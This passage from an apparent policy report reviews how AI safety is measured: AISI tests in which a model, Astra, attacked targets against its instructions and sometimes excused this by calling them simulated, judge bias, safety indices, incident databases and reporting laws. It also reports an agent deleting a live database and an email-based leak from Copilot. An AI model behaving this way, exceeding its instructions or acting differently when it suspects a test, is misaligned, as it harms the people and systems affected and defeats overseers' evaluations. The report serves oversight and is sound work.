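Souly and colleagues found signs of the second effect. Astra often discussed whether its surroundings were real, and sometimes justified an attack by saying that the target was simulated. It appeared to do this more often than Sol or GPT-5.5, so recognition may explain part of the gap between the models.

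But a stated reason may not be the real cause. Astra once called a string of characters fake because it was 63 characters long, when it had 64. It also attacked targets it had earlier described as probably real. AISI adds that Astra broke its instructions whether or not it believed the targets existed. That is a good reason to take the result seriously, but not to assume that Astra would attack real projects 29.2% of the time.

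AISI's main remedy was to make the simulation more convincing. It gave the auditor tools for handling details that the auditor often got wrong, and more chances to rewind and correct a mistake. AISI also began checking each of the model's messages separately for remarks about the simulation, because tools that checked a whole transcript at once had missed some. For a fair comparison, a tester should report these remarks for every model and show the failure rates with and without the runs that contain them. Leaving those runs out altogether could introduce a new bias, since a model may be more likely to comment on the simulation in the same scenarios where it is more likely to misbehave.

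### Automated judges

Nobody can read thousands of long transcripts closely, so testers rely on language models to score them. A model may score other models from its own developer more leniently, perhaps because their style is familiar. In the September test, an Anthropic model ran the simulation and all the tested models came from OpenAI, so favouritism towards Claude couldn't have affected the ranking. It could if a tester used the same set-up to compare Claude with GPT.

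Small differences in a judge's accuracy matter a lot when failures are rare. Suppose two models both fail in 2% of runs and the judge catches every failure, but wrongly flags 1% of one model's clean runs and 3% of the other's. The reported failure rates would be about 3% and 5%. That false gap is as large as the one in the example above, and more runs would only make the tester more confident in it.

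The best remedy is to have people mark a random sample of each model's runs, including runs that the judge passed, and to publish the judge's error rates for each model. AISI checked its cheating monitor against cases that people had identified, and AISI's *Science of Evaluations* lists a statistical framework from July 2025 for assessing automated judges. Using judges from two or more developers and hiding the tested model's name would also help, but neither would remove the bias completely, because models can often be recognised by their style.

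### Training to the test

A developer can raise a model's score by training it on the test, or on very similar examples, without making the model safer elsewhere. This can happen without any intention to cheat. After a serious incident, a responsible developer will train its models not to repeat it, which makes a test based on that incident easier for them to pass. OpenAI's figure of 0% for Astra comes from a test based on an incident, so an overseer should want to see the result repeated in scenarios that OpenAI has never seen.

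When a model may have already seen a test, the usual remedy is to write a new one. OpenAI worried that Astra might already have seen the contents of a public test of cyber capability, so it built another from 20 flaws disclosed more recently. This also works for safety tests, provided that an outsider writes the new scenarios and keeps them private until after the test. AISI published five randomly chosen examples from its September test, which lets readers judge how realistic the scenarios are without giving developers the full set.

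New versions of an old scenario won't reveal a kind of failure nobody has thought of. AISI acknowledges this limitation of its September test, which looked for one type of misconduct already known from earlier incidents. An overseer should therefore set aside part of every testing budget for open-ended searches, and keep the results out of the comparison until somebody has run the same scenarios on every model.

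### A minimum common protocol

AISI's tests and the mistakes it has disclosed suggest a short list of rules that any institute could follow:

1. Say whether the test measures a model's tendencies, its safeguards or a whole product. Record the exact version and the state of its safeguards.
2. Give every model the same instructions, budget and replies. Run one version with an explicit scope and one without, and report both.
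3. Check beforehand that every task has a permitted solution, unless the test is about impossible tasks. AISI introduced such checks after its faulty prompts in July, yet a network error in its December test still gave the models more access than it intended.
4. Keep agents away from real people and systems, and monitor them as they work. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports that AISI ran the December test with the internet off.
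5. Choose the scenarios, the number of runs and the stopping rule before seeing any results. Don't select scenarios because one of the compared models fails in them.
6. Publish the number of runs and failed runs for each model, with a margin of error, and count attempts separately from successes.
7. Have people check a sample of the scoring for every model, and report signs that the model recognised the test.
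8. Replace some scenarios in each round, but keep others private and unchanged, and run at least one older model again. If the older model's rate changes on the new scenarios and not on the unchanged ones, the new scenarios are easier or harder than those they replaced.

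## Grading developers' safety documents and practices

Outside graders compare developers using their policies, system cards and answers to questionnaires, because tests of a model can't show whether its developer would delay a release, listen to a worried employee or tell a government about a dangerous result.

### The AI Safety Index

The fourth edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, grades nine companies. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its staff collected evidence up to 3 June from company documents, research papers, news reports, benchmark results and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then assigned the grades, among them Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Yi Zeng of Renmin University of China. They worked from 37 indicators in six domains:

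| Domain | Indicators | Examples | Best grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous capabilities, outside testing before release | C+ |
| Current harms | 9 | Safety benchmarks, response to serious incidents, military use | B− |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | Measurable risk thresholds, authority over releases | B− |
| Existential safety | 4 | Plans for controlling future systems, safety research | D+ |
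| Governance and accountability | 4 | Legal structure, protection of whistleblowers | B |
| Information sharing | 10 | Published rules for model behaviour, incident reporting, positions on AI laws | B+ |

Each reviewer reads the evidence for a whole domain, decides which indicators matter most, and gives each company one letter grade for the domain rather than grading every indicator. The institute converts the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averages them across reviewers. A company's overall score is the unweighted average of its six domain scores.

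| Company | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.64) | C+ | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | C (2.10) | C+ | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | C− (1.76) | C | C (2.01) |
| Meta | D (1.06) | D | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai | F (0.62) | D | D− (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | D− | D− (0.87) |
| xAI | D (1.23) | D | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | F (0.37) | D | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | Not graded | Not graded | F (0.33) |

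Small changes in this table mean little. OpenAI's latest score is 0.02 short of a C+, and the index's text lists it as a C+ in one place. DeepSeek went from an F to a D and back to an F within a year. Its practices are unlikely to have improved and then worsened that quickly, so changes in the evidence or in the reviewers' standards probably explain much of the swing. xAI also fell from a D to an F, probably because it didn't return the survey this time and because the institute had added an indicator on serious incidents just as reports emerged that people were using xAI's Grok to make sexual images of minors.

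The ranking can also depend on unpublished decimals. Z.ai ranks above Alibaba Cloud by 0.01 overall, even though Alibaba Cloud's letter grade matches or beats Z.ai's in all six domains. The institute publishes only letter grades for the domains, so outsiders can't check the overall scores.

### How one cell is filled

One of the information-sharing indicators is "Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications". Staff at the Future of Life Institute describe each company's promises to notify governments, its published reports of misuse and what it shares with other developers. OpenAI's entry under government notification was "No information found" in the Winter 2025 edition and "No policy" in the Summer 2026 edition.

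The new entry comes from a survey question. It asked whether the company has a written policy of notifying outside authorities when tests show that a model exceeds the company's "unacceptable-risk" threshold, even if the company never releases the model. OpenAI chose "No policy". This answer improved the evidence but gave no sign that OpenAI had changed its practices. The question was also narrower than the indicator, because it covered dangerous test results but not incidents. California law already required OpenAI to report some incidents, but a reader who saw only the cell could easily conclude that OpenAI had no duty to report anything.

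Other companies' cells contain different kinds of evidence. Anthropic's cell cites a framework that the company wrote to comply with Californian and EU law. Google's cell quotes version 3.0 of its safety framework, although Google reported in the survey that it had already published version 3.1. The cells for DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud are identical, and describe Chinese rules on reporting unlawful content but not the companies' own policies.

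A reviewer has to weigh one company's voluntary promise against another's legal duty, then combine the result with nine other indicators into a single letter grade. If a reviewer weighted all ten equally, incident reporting would make up a tenth of the domain grade and a sixtieth of the overall score. OpenAI received a B− for information sharing, but an overseer who wants to know about its incident reporting should read the cell for that indicator and the survey answer behind it instead.

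### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) measures only how much companies disclose. Researchers at Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) produce it with colleagues at Berkeley, Princeton and MIT. They score each company out of 100, using 100 indicators that cover how the company builds its model, how the model works and how people use it.

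The 2025 edition covers 13 companies. Their average score was 40, down markedly from the year before, according to Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14 each. According to the same source, neither disclosed anything about its training data, its models' risks or what it does to reduce them.

Scores had risen between earlier editions. The first, in 2023, scored ten companies, and the best results ranged from 47 to 54, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. All eight developers scored in both 2023 and 2024 improved, by 19 points on average, though OpenAI gained only one.

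The fall in 2025 doesn't prove that companies became more secretive, because the researchers had added indicators, made several others harder to satisfy and included four companies for the first time. Leaving out two of the new companies, xAI and Midjourney, would raise the average to about 45. To measure the real change, the researchers would also have to score the same companies on the old indicators.

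### Standards for safety reports

System cards are hard to compare, partly because developers decide what to include. A card might report that a model scored 60% on questions about handling viruses. To judge whether that is alarming, readers need to know how experts score on the same questions and how hard the testers tried to get good answers from the model.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin and colleagues, 2025) proposed a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. It has 28 criteria in six categories and includes examples of excellent reporting. Developers can use it as a checklist when writing a report, and outsiders can use it to judge the report. McCaslin and colleagues argue that existing reports often give third parties too little information to vouch for a test's quality.

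*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three frontier developers' reports from spring 2025 with the STREAM standard. The developers wrote those reports before the standard existed, so a missing item shows a gap in the public evidence but doesn't mean the developer broke a commitment. Three reports are too few to rank developers across the industry. Repeating the comparison on newer system cards would be more useful because it could show whether developers have adopted the standard.

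The EU has its own required document. Its Code of Practice offers providers of general-purpose models a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act, and those who sign the safety chapter must write a model report. Measure 7.1 of the Code, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, requires the report to specify how the developer intends the model to behave:

- the principles it should follow
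- how it should prioritise conflicting principles and instructions
- the topics on which it should refuse instructions
- the system prompt, meaning the standing instructions that it receives before a user's first message.

The AI Safety Index can be partly compared with this measure, because it records which companies have published such a specification. Of the five companies in the index, out of nine, that had signed the safety chapter, Anthropic and OpenAI had published detailed specifications, while Google DeepMind, xAI and Mistral had not. Only Anthropic had published both a specification and its system prompts. The others may still have complied with the Code, since companies write the model report for the EU's AI Office and may have given it details they haven't published.

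Two graders should agree more often on whether a report contains a list of refused topics than on whether a company deserves a B or a C, so checklists are a better basis for enforcement than letter grades. But as with benchmarks, complete paperwork doesn't prove that a test is good, so someone still has to judge the test itself.

### How weights can reverse a ranking

Anyone who combines several grades into one has to decide how much each counts. Suppose company A writes excellent safety documents but follows them poorly, so it gets 4 for documents and 2 for practice. Company B gets 3 for documents and 3.5 for practice.

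| Weight on documents / practice | A | B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% / 30% | 3.40 | 3.15 | A |
| 60% / 40% | 3.20 | 3.20 | Tie |
| 30% / 70% | 2.60 | 3.35 | B |

Neither company changes between the rows, but a grader who gives documents more than 60% of the weight will rank A first, and one who gives them less will rank B first.

The same thing could happen in the AI Safety Index. Meta ranks above Z.ai overall, but Z.ai has a C− for current harms and Meta a D−. If current harms made up half of the overall score instead of a sixth, with the other domains sharing the rest equally, Z.ai would overtake Meta. Anthropic's lead depends less on the weights. It comes first in every domain except risk assessment, where OpenAI is ahead by less than one grade step. OpenAI would come first overall only if risk assessment made up more than half of the score, with the other five domains weighted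 equally.

Giving the domains equal weight is also a choice. Governance has four indicators and information sharing has ten, so if reviewers treat the indicators within a domain equally, each governance indicator counts two and a half times as much as each information-sharing indicator. In an index that gives one point per indicator, splitting a topic into more indicators increases its weight, as splitting a benchmark does in Epoch AI's index.

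An index can publish numerical scores for every part and let readers set the weights. It should also report how much each company's rank changes under other reasonable weights. A company that stays first under all of them deserves the top rank, but companies whose order keeps changing should share a rank.

### What grades can and can't do

The Future of Life Institute wants its index to put reputational pressure on companies that might otherwise put commercial interests ahead of safety. Some evidence suggests that grading leads companies to disclose more. The gains in transparency scores between 2023 and 2024 are consistent with this, and five companies answered the institute's survey for the Winter 2025 edition, which *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) describes as a first.

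The evidence that grades change costly decisions is much weaker. By summer 2026, the four highest-ranked companies had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development if their models became too dangerous. Axios led its coverage with this retreat in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Stanford HAI concludes that transparency depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it, rather than on industry-wide incentives. If so, a poor grade will do little to change the behaviour of a company that doesn't mind being secretive.

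A better argument for these indices is their broad coverage. AISI's comparison of cheating included models from two developers, whereas the AI Safety Index covers nine companies on three continents. Reviewers can also examine company arrangements that no model test can assess. They found, for example, that OpenAI's leaders can overrule its Safety Advisory Group, and that xAI's framework gives nobody clear authority to act when a model crosses a threshold. An overseer can learn of such weaknesses before they contribute to an accident. The retreat from pause pledges was an early warning of this kind, although it did not yet show that companies would act differently.

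The main objection is that a company's disclosures don't establish that it is safe. The Future of Life Institute accepts that it can't verify most company claims and struggles to tell poor transparency from poor practice. Candour can also count against a company. OpenAI said in its survey response that outside testers had finished their work only after its staff were already using the model widely. The index cites this as an example of neglected risk, while companies that skipped the question gave reviewers nothing similar to criticise.

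Silence also lowers a grade, and an overseer has good reason to worry about a company that won't answer. But an index should mark an F for lack of evidence differently from an F for known harm, because they call for different responses. Some reviewers found little to evaluate in Mistral's governance, which suggests sending the company questions, while the reported misuse of Grok calls for an investigation.

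Grades also reflect the graders' values. One indicator in the AI Safety Index records whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human abilities, until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. The institute that publishes the index is behind that call. A developer could test its models carefully and still object to the prohibition. Another indicator records whether the company answered the institute's survey. The institute publishes its indicators and evidence, so readers can see these choices, but it keeps each reviewer's grades confidential and lets reviewers set their own weights. Readers therefore can't recalculate a grade to leave out indicators they reject, though releasing the reviewers' grades without names would help.

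Graders may also have personal interests. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) discloses that Klyman took a job at Google in October 2025. The team states that it had finalised all the scores by then, that he took no further part and that a colleague reviewed his contributions. Every index should publish this kind of information.

Finally, the evidence goes out of date. The AI Safety Index stopped collecting evidence in June 2026, the month before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so OpenAI's grade does not reflect the attack. The assessment also centred on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which newer models have since replaced. A company's legal structure or whistleblowing policy changes more slowly, so a grade every six months can still be useful for governance. For harms and test results, the institute could date each cell and update it when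 new evidence appears, without having reviewers regrade everything.

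## Public incident databases

Incident databases collect reports of harm involving AI, mostly from the news. They are the broadest public evidence of what has gone wrong in real use, which an overseer can't learn from a company's policies or pre-release tests. They cover every kind of AI, including chatbots, facial recognition and self-driving cars, so frontier models account for only some of the entries.

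### How the databases find and count events

The AI Incident Database (AIID) relies on volunteers to submit reports, which are mostly news articles but also include legal filings, academic papers and social media posts. Editors group the reports by incident. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that AIID had received 5,866 submissions by spring 2026, 84% of them from 123 named people. Most contributors submit whatever they come across, so the database partly reflects what a small group of people read. A copy taken on 27 July 2026 for *The AI incident disclosure shadow* (Chincholikar and Chawla, 2026) held 1,597 incident records.

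The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses software to build a much larger database, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM). The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the steps. A news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. AIM takes the groups that concern AI, about 1,000 a day. A small language model discards those that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify each article separately, and the event gets the label given to most of its articles, so it counts as a hazard if two of its three articles describe one. Finally, software finds the ten most similar events already in AIM, and a language model decides whether to merge the new event with any of them.

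This process adds articles to an event for only four days. Later coverage, such as a story about a lawsuit, is likely to become a separate entry.

AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) is a manually curated repository. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026) reports that it contains more than 2,200 incidents, all covered by the media. The MIT AI Incident Tracker adds new labels to AIID's incidents and collects none of its own. It had processed 1,366 incidents by March 2026, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026).

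| Database | What qualifies | Source | One entry | Size in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | Alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment that involves an AI system | Volunteers' submissions, mostly news | An incident with all its reports; occasionally a cluster of incidents | 1,597 (July) |
| AIM | Incident: AI leads to harm to health, infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment. Hazard: it plausibly could | News articles | An event, as grouped by software | About 19,011 incidents and hazards (November) |
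| AIAAIC | A sudden public disruption, loss, emergency or crisis that causes harm or could do so | Public sources, mostly media, and submissions | An incident or controversy | More than 2,200 (October) |
| MIT tracker | Same as AIID | AIID | An AIID incident with new labels | 1,366 (March) |

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that the databases differ on whether an event without harm is an incident. AIID and AIAAIC count some near misses as incidents. AIM keeps hazards separate and defines them as any event that could plausibly lead to harm, which covers much more than near misses.

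AIM has about twelve times as many entries as AIID, but in spring 2026 more than a third of its entries were hazards rather than incidents. Mengesha and colleagues searched both databases for cases from 2025 in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. AIM had 77 matching entries, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem. AIID had 12 matches, including six individual cases. The two searches differed slightly, but the result suggests that much of AIM's extra size comes from repeated coverage.

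Before an event appears in any of these databases, somebody has to notice the harm, recognise that AI was involved, record it and report it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit its definition. Mengesha and colleagues stress that the losses at each step multiply. If half of the remaining events got through each of these six steps, fewer than 2% would reach the database. A chatbot's shocking answer to an English-speaking user will probably get through, but a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English probably won't, because its victims may not know about it or be able to afford a lawsuit.

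### Labels by cause and by harm

Researchers sort incidents using two families of labels, or taxonomies, one of which describes causes. In this family, the Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy records what the system was for, which technology it used and what technical fault made it fail, and marks each label as "known" or "potential". The MIT causal taxonomy classifies events by whether a person or an AI system caused them, whether they were intentional and whether they happened before or after deployment.

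The other family describes harms. The AI Harm Framework, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), separates tangible harms, such as injury or financial loss, from intangible ones, and actual harms from possible ones. The MIT domain taxonomy divides risks into seven broad areas and 24 subdivisions.

A wrongful arrest after a false facial recognition match could have one label for its cause, such as "biased training data", and another for its harm, such as "human-rights violation". An engineer trying to prevent a repeat needs the cause label, and a regulator deciding which harms to prioritise needs the harm label. A database can therefore use both families of labels without conflict.

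According to Sidhu and colleagues, nobody has applied any of these taxonomies to the whole of AIID. The labels are optional, and Krawczyk and colleagues found that most records contain only basic facts such as the date, the system and the people harmed. Of 307 incidents that Chincholikar and Chawla studied, only 40 had usable severity information from CSET's framework. Causes are especially hard to label because news articles rarely explain the technical fault. Categories also go out of date. A taxonomy of methods that predates the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would put most new incidents under "other".

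Language models can label incidents much faster than people can. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, used one to apply both MIT taxonomies to all 1,200 incidents in an October 2025 copy of AIID. The labelled set becomes incomplete as new incidents arrive, and the labels can't include facts that the reports left out. AIM's software labels every new event for harm and severity, partly following the OECD's common reporting framework, but AIM's standard fields don't require a technical cause. Anyone who counts incidents by label should therefore first check how many have no label.

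### Estimating how many events are missing

Capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake, can also estimate how many incidents are missing from two databases. Ecologists mark the fish in one catch, then check how many fish in a second catch have marks.

Suppose database A has 200 events from one year, database B has 150, and 60 of these are in both. Together they list 290 different events. B has 60 of A's 200 events, or 30%. If it also has 30% of all events, the total is:

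N = (A × B) / both = (200 × 150) / 60 = 500

That would leave 210 events missing from both databases.

The calculation assumes that being in A makes an event no more likely to be in B. This is a poor assumption for AIID and AIM, which probably share many of their news sources, as Mengesha and colleagues point out. A story that dozens of newspapers cover is likely to be in both databases, and a short item in a local paper may be in neither. The example below produces exactly the same counts as before, but the true total is 1,000:

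| Events | True number | In A | In B | In both | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widely reported | 100 | 80 | 60 | 48 | 100 |
| Barely reported | 900 | 120 | 90 | 12 | 900 |
| All together | 1,000 | 200 | 150 | 60 | 500 |

The formula gives the correct total for each group but only half of the overall total when applied to all the events together. Most of the overlap comes from the widely reported events, which makes both databases look more complete than they are. Estimating the groups separately fixes this in the example, but it can't account for events that no newspaper reported, because neither database could have included them.

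Mistakes in matching have the opposite effect. If a researcher failed to recognise 20 of the 60 shared events, perhaps because the databases described them differently, the estimate would rise to 750. The MIT tracker is useless as a second list because all its incidents come from AIID, so the formula would return AIID's size. A much better second list would come from a source that doesn't depend on the news, such as reports that companies must file with a regulator.

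### Reading trends from incomplete counts

A rise in recorded incidents can mean that AI has become more dangerous, that more people are using it or that journalists are paying more attention. AIM grew from 14,530 entries in spring 2026 to about 19,011 by mid-November, but the OECD notes on AIM's website that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts AIM's reports into 14 themes and tracks whether each theme's share of coverage is rising, falling or intermittent. These shares are a useful guide to media attention, but a theme's share can fall while its incidents increase if coverage of other themes grows faster.

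#### The SORT framework

Mengesha and colleagues try to separate these explanations by first defining a precise question. Their SORT framework requires an analyst to name the subject at risk, the opportunity for harm, the risk event to count and the timeframe. The analyst then estimates the number of harmful events and the number of opportunities in two periods. If the evidence is too weak for even a rough estimate, the analyst should abstain.

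Their main example asks how often chatbots responded badly when users in the US raised suicide or self-harm. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The researchers applied this rate to an estimate of all US chatbot users, then used OpenAI's test results to estimate how often the responses were bad:

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
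|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times as many |
| Conversations with a bad response | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times as many |
| Share with a bad response | 60% | 33% | Almost halved |

They classify the trend as "mitigating", meaning that each conversation has become safer while more people are exposed. Total harm still grew. When they allowed for uncertainty in the estimates, the result was 58.6% "mitigating", 31.6% "unclassifiable" and 9.8% "escalating", which means that both use and the risk per use are growing.

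The example shows how misleading a simple count would be, but the improvement comes almost entirely from OpenAI's figures for its own models. The researchers assume that other companies' chatbots behave the same way. OpenAI also tested its models on deliberately challenging conversations, so the 60% is probably too high for ordinary ones. The incident databases barely affected the result because they contained a handful of cases, compared with an estimate of millions.

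SORT works less well for deliberate attacks, since attackers don't report their attempts. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trends for cyberattacks or deepfake scams. They could classify the trend for voice-cloning fraud, but only by using a weak measure of how many people criminals had targeted.

#### The public-health approach

Health agencies, which often have to act before they have reliable case counts, declare which phase an outbreak is in. Abraham and colleagues adapt this practice to AI, defining six phases for a type of incident: no known cases, rare, rapidly expanding, endemic without effective controls, endemic with controls, and rare because controls work. Each phase calls for different measures, from early-warning monitoring to mandatory reporting and audits.

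They infer the phase by correcting incident counts for reporting delays, dividing them by a measure of use and adjusting for media attention. They tried this on 75 self-driving car incidents from AIID, dated between July 2014 and February 2025. Reports arrived 170 days after the event on average, so the latest months in a database usually look safer than they were. More than half of the months had no incidents at all. The researchers had an unusually good record for comparison because California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report collisions and miles driven.

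The researchers concluded that statistical models fed with media reports can't determine the phase reliably, but that a panel of experts could do so by combining the models' output with knowledge of the field. This is sensible, but as they acknowledge, experts may draw the boundaries differently. A good test would be to give several panels the same data and see whether they agree.

Their second case, deepfakes, is closer to what an overseer would usually face, because nobody knows how many people use the technology. The researchers estimated use from the number of "stars" developers gave eight open-source projects on GitHub. Stars measure developers' interest rather than attempted fraud, and they don't cover commercial tools, so any rate calculated from them is very rough.

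Public demand for such verdicts is still strong. Abraham and colleagues recall that an AIID blog post in 2026 called deepfake fraud "a default business model". Four days later, a Guardian headline cited a "study" for the claim that this fraud was happening on an industrial scale. The paper by Abraham and colleagues and the SORT paper share several authors, including AIID's founder, so they are not independent endorsements of the epidemiological approach.

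### A registry for AI agents

General databases rarely record what an investigator needs to know about an agent, such as which tools it could use and whether anyone had attacked it. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) built a database with fields for these details. They searched 17 kinds of public source, including the press, security advisories, court records and academic papers, and found 602 candidate records. Merging 115 duplicates left 487, each with a source and a supporting quotation.

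The registry separates events that harmed someone from demonstrations that harm was possible. For example, it counts an incident in July 2025 as harm because a coding agent on the platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database despite repeated instructions not to make changes. A month earlier, researchers had shown that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data. The registry counts this as a demonstration because nobody documented harm to a customer.

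| How the event became public | Records | Real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack seen in real use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Flaw that researchers or others disclosed responsibly | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Overall, 38% of the records involve real harm. This figure depends mainly on how many flaws researchers publish, so it doesn't measure the risk of using an agent. The same problem also affects comparisons between types of agent. Among generative systems that acted themselves, 54% of the records for fully autonomous agents involve real harm, compared with 8% for assistants, but most of the assistant records come from disclosed flaws and demonstrations. If we count only attacks in real use and failures without an attacker, the shares are 30 of 33 for autonomous agents and 6 of 7 for assistants, which are too similar to support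 any conclusion about autonomy.

The registry is more useful for finding gaps in tests. Kumar and colleagues compared it with InjecAgent, a benchmark of 1,054 cases in which an attacker hides instructions in material an agent reads. None of those cases covers an agent that does damage without an attacker, yet the registry has 92 such failures. An overseer could design new tests from these failures without knowing how common they are.

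One curator first labeled the registry's records, and the second reviewer could see those labels, so the review doesn't show whether two people working independently would agree. The researchers' employer sells security products for agents, a conflict of interest they disclose. They searched in English. For 390 of the 487 records, the sources don't show whether the safeguards worked, so the registry can't show which safeguards are effective.

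### Incidents missing from securities filings

Public databases can also expose gaps in official records. Chincholikar and Chawla examined whether US-listed companies mention AI incidents in their filings to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Of the 1,389 AIID incidents dated from 2019 to 2026, they matched 307 to 21 companies. For each matched incident, they searched the company's annual, quarterly and current reports from the following 12 months. They fixed their main categories and analyses in advance.

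| Closest mention in the filings | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| A related legal case or investigation | 3 | 1.0% |
| General language about the same technology or type of harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

Only seven incidents (2.3%, 95% interval 0.9% to 4.6%) had a specific mention of the event or its legal consequences. The general language matched both the technology and the type of harm for only 84 of the 278 incidents.

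The disclosed cases mostly involved large costs or legal trouble. Zillow reported charges of about $304 million for closing a business that used an algorithm to buy and sell homes. General Motors reported $478 million for restructuring Cruise, its self-driving car company. None of the 57 incidents involving errors by generative AI led to a specific disclosure.

The main result is fairly robust. The researchers read every relevant filing for 40 incidents with no specific disclosure and found no disclosures they had missed. When they excluded the five companies with the most incidents, 92.5% of the remaining incidents still had no specific mention. The count of seven is less certain, because a second coder disagreed with all three classifications in the legal category.

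But the result doesn't show that companies broke the law, because they generally have to tell investors about events that matter financially, and many AI incidents don't. The study also excluded 243 incidents linked to private companies, which at the time included OpenAI, so it provides little evidence about some of the most important frontier developers. Its method would be more useful to an overseer with its own reporting rules, who could ask a company why a serious incident appeared in the news but not in the official reports.

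### Failures by model and events inside companies

Public databases are good at revealing new kinds of harm, because one well-documented case is enough to show that something can happen. They can't be used to calculate failure rates for individual models. The AI Incident Database's basic fields identify the system and its alleged deployer but not the exact version or its safeguards, and the database doesn't record how much people use each model. Even the company is often unclear. For 798 of the 1,389 incidents that Chincholikar and Chawla started with, the record named either no identifiable company or one they couldn't match with confidence.

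Public databases rarely include events inside companies unless somebody discloses them. Anthropic found through its own monitoring that a model sometimes worked around safety controls, which no journalist could have discovered from outside. *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) explains why companies share so little. McGregor founded the AI Incident Database (AIID) and expected companies and governments to contribute their own incident records, but eight years after he began the project, they mostly have not.

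He blames legal liability. A detailed account of what went wrong helps engineers prevent a repeat, but it can also help a victim's lawyer in court. In March 2026, a jury found Meta and Google liable in a case about social media addiction, with roughly 2,000 similar lawsuits pending. Companies still collect complaints and bug reports, which serve some of the same purposes, but avoid calling them incidents. Companies also resist government collection of data that could increase their liability, which makes it politically difficult.

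McGregor recommends that companies collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn the lessons into engineering requirements without increasing the companies' legal risk. He wants governments to start with AI security incidents, because governments already share data about software vulnerabilities and companies accept this. Governments could cover other kinds of harm once they have the staff and systems to handle them.

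The advice to companies could make products safer, but it would give an overseer no new information and could make it harder for people who have suffered harm to prove their case. The advice to governments is more promising, although a scheme limited to security could miss many serious failures. In the Agent Incident Registry, 87 of the 184 records of real harm involve no attacker. A chatbot that encourages a user's suicidal thoughts wouldn't normally count as a security incident either. Governments that start with security would need to set a date for extending the scheme, or it could exclude those harms indefinitely.

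## Incident reports required or requested by governments

Companies rarely publish their own failures, so three US states and the EU require them to report the most serious incidents. The US federal government still relies mostly on requests.

### Who must report, and how fast

The state laws apply to frontier developers, who train models above the 10^26 FLOP threshold. *California SB 53* (2025) requires them to report incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York's reporting rules, in the state legislature's *Reporting* (2026), take effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, takes effect the same day, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

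The EU's AI Act creates two duties to report incidents, which draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) also distinguishes. Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or critical infrastructure, whatever model the systems run on. According to the law firm Freshfields, these providers must notify the market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce product rules, in the countries where the incident occurred.

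Under Article 55, providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models with systemic risk report to the AI Office. The voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) gives its signatories fixed reporting deadlines. CSET notes that regulators will presume that companies following the code comply with the Act.

| Rule | Who reports | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovering the incident |
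| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers whose models have a link to the state | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after confirming the incident or having reason to believe it occurred |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers | Emergency management agency and attorney general | 72 hours after having reason to believe it occurred |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | National market surveillance authorities | 2 days for widespread infringements or serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise |
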